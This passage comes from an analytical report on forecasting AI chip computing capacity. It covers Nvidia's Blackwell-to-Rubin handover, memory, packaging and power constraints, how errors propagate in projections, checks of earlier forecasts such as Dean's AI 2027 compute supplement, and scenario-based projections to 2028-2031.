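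Whether that is possible depends on how quickly Rubin replaces Blackwell. Suppose a wafer of Rubin chips provides four times as much computing as a wafer of Blackwell chips, and treat the past year's output as all Blackwell. If Blackwell makes up half of new capacity, the average wafer provides 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4) = 1.6 times as much computing as in the past year, which leaves the fast case about 10% short. If Blackwell makes up only a quarter, the average wafer provides 2.3 times as much, which is more than enough. Rapid growth therefore fits better with a fast switch to Rubin than with the slow one in the main example. TSMC could also expand faster, and Nvidia has signed agreements with other packaging companies, including SPIL and Amkor.

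Epoch AI estimates that packaging happens about eight weeks before a chip is sold, and that the processor dies are finished about ten weeks before the sale. A shortage should therefore show up in production data roughly two months before it affects sales.

High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor, looks like the tighter limit. Its three main makers are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Samsung expects the gap between supply and demand for AI memory to widen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*. Moody's found that buyers had already booked almost all of the supply for 2027 and 2028. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multiyear memory agreements. Those agreements should protect Nvidia's output, but they may leave less memory for smaller chip designers.

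The memory check works only with physical quantities, because the number of chips can't exceed the gigabytes of memory produced divided by the gigabytes in each chip. Public estimates are mostly in dollars, including Epoch AI's, which show the market growing from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. When prices rise as fast as they did in 2026, sales in dollars overstate the growth in supply. Part of the increase in Nvidia's commitments may likewise be higher prices for the same amount of memory.

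Power comes last because it limits where chips can run more than how many Nvidia can sell. About 93% of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centres, so its guidance implies about $690 billion in data-centre sales in fiscal 2028. Those systems would need 17 gigawatts at $40 billion per gigawatt, or 28 gigawatts at Blackwell's $25 billion. Satariano and colleagues cite a SemiAnalysis estimate that the world's data centres used 64 gigawatts in 2025 and will use four times as much by the end of 2030. Nvidia's forecast fits within the implied average increase of 38 gigawatts a year, though other designers' chips and ordinary servers also need power.

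Better efficiency eases the limit. Epoch AI found that the record for power in a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven, which implies that computing per watt at the largest sites has grown about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, the power added each year would have to grow about 1.8-fold in the fast case. But a grid connection can still take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe. If new chips have to wait for power, Blackwell and older generations will make up a larger share of running capacity than of capacity sold.

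### Published projections for 2027 and beyond

The most widely read current projection comes from Satariano and colleagues, who used Epoch AI's data. Early in their article, they write that the world has about 20 million AI chips and will have about 200 million by the end of 2028. But a later paragraph gives the 200 million in H100 equivalents (H100e), and the 20 million matches Epoch AI's estimate of H100e sold by the end of 2025. The projection is therefore of computing capacity, not the number of chips. If chips added from now on averaged 5 H100e each, for example, the extra 180 million H100e would take only 36 million chips.

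In the article, capacity doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, going from 20 million to 200 million H100e takes two and a half years, so the calculation seems to start in mid-2026. But companies had already sold 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and starting then would give 320 million by the end of 2028. The article's 200 million could still be right for chips in operation, if installation takes about six months.

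The fast case in the worked example reaches about 210 million H100e in mid-2028, half a year earlier than the article projects. With flat spending, the total at the end of 2028 would be under 140 million. If 200 million is correct for capacity sold, the stock will have grown about 2.1-fold a year from mid-2026. Blackwell would then make up about 17% of the stock at the end of 2028 on the half-and-none ramp.

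A quite different method starts from Nvidia's share price. In principle, a company's market value equals the cash that investors expect it to earn in future, discounted for time and risk. The method finds the growth in cash flow that would justify the current value, then converts it into sales and chips. The conversion for a single year is:

GPUs sold worldwide = Nvidia's revenue × fraction from GPUs ÷ price per GPU ÷ Nvidia's market share

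One such calculation used the $250 billion in revenue that analysts then expected Nvidia to earn in 2027. It assumed that 92% of that revenue would come from GPUs, that each GPU would sell for $18,000, and that Nvidia would have 80% of the market, which gave about 16 million GPUs for that year. Nvidia's guidance now implies about three times as much revenue. For 2030, the calculation relied on Nvidia's share price and gave a range of 15 million to 250 million GPUs.

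The range is so wide because the same share price is consistent with very different futures. Investors may expect Nvidia to keep its market share and high margins, in which case it can justify the price by selling relatively few chips. Or they may expect the market to grow enormously while competition drives down prices and margins. The price might also be an average that includes a small chance of extraordinary profits. Even if we knew exactly what investors expected, we could work out only the number of chips, not their generation or speed. The method can therefore test whether a revenue forecast is wildly out of line with the market, but it can't provide the inputs needed to project each generation's share.

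## How far the projections can be wrong

The largest error in projecting a generation's share one or two years ahead usually comes from misjudging when buyers will switch to newer chips. For the generations on sale today, growth in spending matters more in projections beyond about three years. The best-known forecast that can be checked against later data, from April 2025, came within about 10% of the capacity sold by the end of that year, but its growth rate was too low.

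### Errors that cancel in a share

If every Nvidia price in a revenue-based estimate is 10% too high, every Nvidia chip count is about 9% too low. Each generation's share of Nvidia's capacity stays the same, but its share of all designers' capacity changes slightly. In September 2025, Blackwell made up 36% of the capacity that the five main designers had sold, and all Nvidia chips together made up 67%. Correcting the prices would raise every Nvidia count by 10% and Blackwell's share to 37%.

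An error in one generation's capacity doesn't cancel. For a generation with share s, a small error of x% in its capacity changes the share by about

s × (1 − s) × x percentage points

Estimates are most sensitive to error in the middle of a handover between chip generations. A 10% error moves a share of 50% by 2.5 points, but a share of 5% by only half a point.

Crediting revenue to the wrong generation overstates that generation's chip count and understates the count for the right one. The effect is visible when comparing Epoch AI's modelled counts with Nvidia's own counts through October 2025. The table leaves out Ampere and the chips Nvidia made for China.

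| | Hopper chips | Blackwell chips | Blackwell's share of chips | Blackwell's share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's counts | 4.0 million | 3.0 million | 43% | 65% |
| Epoch AI's model | 4.3 million | 2.54 million | 37% | 60% |

The two totals differ by only 2%, so checking the total number of chips would not have revealed the problem. Blackwell's share differs by nearly 6 percentage points, whether measured in chips or in capacity.

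If the model assigned Hopper $9 billion that belonged to Blackwell, correcting the error would raise Blackwell's share of capacity to 64% and close two-thirds of the gap. It would also raise total capacity, because a dollar buys more computing from Blackwell. The correction would remove 300,000 H100e of Hopper chips and add about 560,000 H100e of Blackwell chips.

### What a 90% interval covers

Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's sales database span a factor of about two, or a factor of roughly 1.5 in either direction from the median. Nvidia's intervals are narrower, and those for new chips can be much wider. For the third quarter of 2025, the interval is 461,000 to 638,000 for Nvidia's B300 and 24,000 to 78,000 for Google's TPU v7.

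The B300 figures show how a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation with randomly drawn inputs, combines errors. The price range allows an error of about 14% in either direction, and the top of the interval for the chip count is 18% above the median. If the simulation draws its inputs independently, everything other than price contributes about 11%. The combined error is less than the sum of the two because a random draw rarely has both price and the other inputs at their extremes. If the inputs tended to be wrong together, the top of the interval would be about 26% above the median.

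The uncertainty in a total over several quarters also depends on whether the errors move together. Epoch AI gives a separate interval for each type of chip in each quarter. If those errors are independent, they partly offset each other, and the upper end of the 90% interval for all Blackwell chips through October 2025 is about 2.71 million. If they move together, it is 2.97 million. Nvidia's count of 3 million is more than four standard deviations above the model's estimate in the first case, but less than two in the second. The second case is more plausible, because the model uses the same price range for a Blackwell chip in every quarter.

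The uncertainty in a generation's share also depends on whether the errors in the capacity estimates go in the same direction or opposite ones. Suppose two generations have equal capacity, and each estimate has a 90% interval of ±15%. If the errors always match, each share is exactly 50%. If they are independent, the share is uncertain by about 5 points either way, and if they are always opposite, by 7.5 points. A price error common to both generations makes the errors match, while revenue assigned to the wrong generation makes them opposite. The published intervals for each generation don't show how the errors are related, so an interval for a share has to be calculated from the shares in every simulation run.

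The intervals also exclude chip makers that Epoch AI doesn't track. If those makers hold 10% of the world's capacity, a generation with 50% of the tracked total has 45% of the true total. The ratio between any two tracked generations stays the same.

The intervals also don't cover errors in the model itself, such as the mistaken assumptions behind Epoch AI's first Trainium2 estimate. An assumed trend can be wrong in a similar way. Epoch AI's 90% interval for annual growth since 2022 was 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold, but growth since 2024 has been about 2.5-fold. Epoch AI calculated the interval from the scatter of past quarters around a single exponential trend, not as a range for future growth, so even its low end would have been too high as a forecast.

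Agreement between two methods is less reassuring than it seems. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of the computing capacity available to China. One adds up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services, and comes to 2.7 million H100e. The other starts from the work China's AI industry does and comes to 2.8 million. The two researchers didn't share their numbers until both had finished.

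The 2.8 million estimate assumes that 20% of the fleet is working at any moment. ChinaTalk gives a plausible range of 10% to 30%, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. ChinaTalk also accepts that both estimates could be wrong by amounts that happen to match. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* gives only 1.16 million H100e for Chinese companies at the end of 2025, though this may not include computing rented abroad.

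### How errors grow with the horizon

The table applies the steady-growth formula, G^(−t), to today's capacity, assuming no chips are retired. It compares slow growth (1.7× a year) with fast growth (3.3× a year).

| Years ahead | Today's capacity as a share of the total, G = 1.7 | G = 3.3 | Ratio of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 30% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 35% | 9% | 3.8 |
| 4 | 12% | 0.8% | 14 |

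The gap between the two shares in percentage points is widest after about 15 months and then narrows because both approach zero, but the ratio between them keeps growing. A four-year projection is therefore fairly reliable for judging whether old chips will still make up a meaningful share of capacity, but not for estimating how many times larger the new fleet will be.

The next table changes one input at a time to show which ones affect the result most. It starts from the fast case of the worked projection, in which spending grows 1.7-fold a year and price-performance 1.5-fold. In that case, Blackwell provides 25% of the capacity added in the first year, 5% in the second and none after that, so its share of total capacity is 35% in mid-2027, 17% in mid-2028 and 2.5% in mid-2030.

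| Input | Range tested | Blackwell's share, mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover to newer chips | Six months earlier to six months later | 25–50% | 10–26% | 1.5–3.9% |
| Spending | Doubles each year to stays flat | 34–38% | 15–24% | 1.6–9.4% |
| Price-performance | Rises 1.7-fold to 1.3-fold a year | 34–36% | 15–18% | 1.8–3.7% |
| Service life | Four years to no retirement | 35% | 17% | 1.4–2.5% |

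If the handover from Blackwell to Rubin happens six months later than projected, Blackwell's share of added capacity rises to 50% in the first year and 10% in the second. If it happens six months earlier, those shares fall to 10% and zero. Rubin is already shipping, so a shortage of Rubin systems is now a bigger risk to the Blackwell projection than a late launch.

The timing of the handover between chip generations has the largest effect on the projections after one and two years. Spending begins to have a larger effect during the third year, because small differences in yearly growth compound while the handover happens only once. Service life has little effect until 2030, when a four-year life would have removed every chip sold before mid-2026, including half of the Blackwell capacity that would otherwise still be running. This ranking depends on the range chosen for each input. The ranges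 are judgements rather than probabilities, and narrowing any of them would lower that input's rank.

The ranking is different for a generation that isn't on sale yet. In the fast case, chips sold in the second half of 2029 make up 23% of all capacity in mid-2030. If a new generation was due to take over all sales in mid-2029 but launched six months late, its share in mid-2030 would be 23 percentage points lower. Launch dates therefore remain the largest uncertainty for the newest generation at any horizon.

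Long-range spending forecasts suggest that the fast case may be too fast for a four-year projection. S&P Global (2026) forecasts that combined revenue from three kinds of AI infrastructure work will grow 28% a year, from $337 billion in 2025 to about $1.16 trillion in 2030. The market research firm IDC, quoted by Chip Briefing, expects AI infrastructure investment to grow from $318 billion in 2025 to more than $1 trillion by 2029, or at least 33% a year. If chip spending grew by 30% a year from mid-2026, Blackwell would hold 5% of capacity in mid-2030, twice its share in the fast case.

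### Forecasts that can now be checked

The most useful test comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. A supplement to the scenario, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected that the world's AI computing capacity would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. Dean gave the growth rate as 2.25-fold a year, which is consistent with a tenfold rise over two and three-quarter years (2.3-fold a year).

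The table compares Dean's figures with Epoch AI's later estimates, after the Trainium2 correction.

| Million H100e | Dean, April 2025 | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Added in 2024 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Total at end of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| Added in 2025 | 11 | 13 |
| Total at end of 2025 | 18 | 20 |
| Total at end of 2026 | 40 | About 52, if recent growth continues |

Dean's total for 2024 was higher than Epoch AI's because it included more older chips. Dean put the stock at the end of 2023 at 4 million H100e, while Epoch AI's data, which leave out many early sales, add up to 1.6 million. This larger starting stock partly hid how much Dean underestimated growth. Dean's total rises 2.1-fold from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled.

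The last row relies on Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which puts growth in the year to mid-2026 at 2.6-fold. Companies had probably sold 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026, three months before Dean's date.

Whether the forecast was too low also depends on what "available" capacity means. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Dean's forecast of 18 million is above both estimates but below the capacity sold.

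The units don't match perfectly either. Dean multiplies a chip's operations by their bit width, which raises the B300's figure because its 4-bit rate is unusually high. Dean also leaves out weak chips such as the H20. These differences have opposite effects on the total and probably change it by less than a tenth.

Dean expected shortages of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit growth in chip production to 1.65-fold a year. Dean assumed packaging capacity would double, then divided by 1.2 to allow for harder manufacturing. Packaging capacity nearly doubled during 2025, so the allowance may have been too large. Dean was right about the next launch, with Rubin entering mass production in late 2026.

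The scenario's publisher, AI Futures Project, has also graded it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found growth in computing "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run, while overall progress on the scenario's quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted speed. Computing capacity was therefore among the easier things to forecast over those nine months, but that is a short test, and many of the chips for 2025 were already on order when Dean wrote.

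Forecasts for single products have a more mixed record. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Amazon later disclosed 1.4 million in total, of which Epoch AI assigns about 300,000 to 2024. That leaves 1.1 million for 2025 (about 740,000 H100e), which matches the forecast. The match is partly luck, since the split between years is rough and chips leave the factory some time before they reach a data centre. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 180,000 Trainium3 chips can't be checked, because Amazon hasn't said how many it received.

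Intel's targets for its Gaudi accelerators turned out much worse. The company missed a sales target of $500 million in 2024, then aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025. Each chip roughly matches one H100 on paper, so the target amounted to about the same number of H100e. In mid-2025 Intel wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory, and Epoch AI doubts that it came close to the 2025 target. Counting the target as sales would have added only about 1% to the estimate of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. A seller's target for an unproven chip can therefore be badly wrong without much changing the projected shares of the large generations.

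### Breaks in the trend

A forecaster who extended a smooth trend from the end of 2022 would have badly underestimated Nvidia's shipments in 2023. At the slow pace of 2022, quarterly shipments would have risen from 77,000 H100e at the end of that year to about 90,000 a year later. At 2.3-fold a year, the average growth of Nvidia's installed capacity since 2019, they would have reached about 180,000. Nvidia actually shipped about 450,000 H100e that quarter, nearly all of it in Hopper chips, so the forecaster would have underestimated Hopper's share too.

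Export rules can nearly end a product's sales within months. Quarterly shipments of the H20 rose 2.6-fold in a year, to 362,000 chips in the first quarter of 2025. At the same pace, they would have reached about 585,000 in the third quarter. But the US government restricted exports in April, and third-quarter shipments were 17,000. Because of the same controls, AMD took an $800 million charge on its MI308, a chip for the Chinese market.

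The collapse in H20 sales hardly affected the world total, because the missing chips would have provided only about 2% of the capacity sold that quarter. But a projection of China's capacity that didn't anticipate the collapse would have been very wrong. Some demand moved to other designers. Cambricon's sales of the Siyuan 590 rose from about 25,000 in 2024 to 110,000 in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the H20 ban probably helped.

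A chip launch can break a trend in either direction. AMD's MI325X sold poorly against Nvidia's B200, and the capacity AMD shipped fell from about 160,000 H100e in the first quarter of 2025 to 105,000 in the second. A trend fitted in June would have projected a further fall, but AMD then brought out the MI350 series ahead of schedule, and shipments nearly doubled to 203,000 H100e.

The sales data do not yet include a general fall in investment, so a trend fitted to them cannot predict one. Epoch AI warns that rapid growth in capital spending is not guaranteed after 2026. If the leading AI companies end up using most of the world's capacity, capital spending would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, to sustain their recent fourfold yearly growth. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

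### Scenarios instead of one interval

A wide interval around a smooth trend can include the results of all these breaks, but it doesn't distinguish between them. Scenarios do, because each has its own consistent set of inputs. The table shows three scenarios for mid-2028, with the total in mid-2026 set at 100.

| Scenario | Blackwell's share | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Spending grows 1.7-fold a year and Rubin arrives as expected | 17% | 661 |
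| Spending grows 1.7-fold a year and the handover is six months late | 26% | 661 |
| Spending grows 1.7-fold for one year, then halves | 25% | 377 |

A late handover from Blackwell to Rubin and a fall in spending give nearly the same Blackwell share but very different total computing capacity. The late handover would reduce the total somewhat, since Blackwell provides less computing per dollar than Rubin, but a fall in spending would reduce it much more. An interval for Blackwell's share alone would not show this difference, which matters to anyone planning power supplies or estimating how much computing a country has.

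Averaging the scenarios can also mislead. If the expected case has a 60% chance and the other two have 20% each, the average share is 20%, which none of the scenarios produces. These probabilities are illustrative, but real ones would involve just as much judgement.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026) uses scenarios to project Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity, rather than a chip generation's share. It projects that world capacity will grow from 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. Europe would hold about 5% of that if current policies continue and 15% if it builds much more. The world total is the same in both scenarios, on the grounds that the chip industry already produces nearly as much as it can.

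Europe 2031 also assumes that growth will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limits on the machines that print the most advanced chips. If growth fell in a straight line between those rates over five years, capacity would rise about 14-fold, compared with 52-fold at a constant 2.2-fold a year. Today's chips would make up 7% of total capacity with the slowdown and 2% without it.

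Scenarios can still miss an important change in the trend. A list written in mid-2022 could easily have left out the surge in demand that followed ChatGPT. But a forecaster can drop or reweight scenarios as evidence arrives. If Rubin's share of Nvidia's revenue stays near 20% in early 2027 while total revenue keeps rising, a late handover becomes more likely. If orders for both generations fall, the investment scenario becomes more likely.
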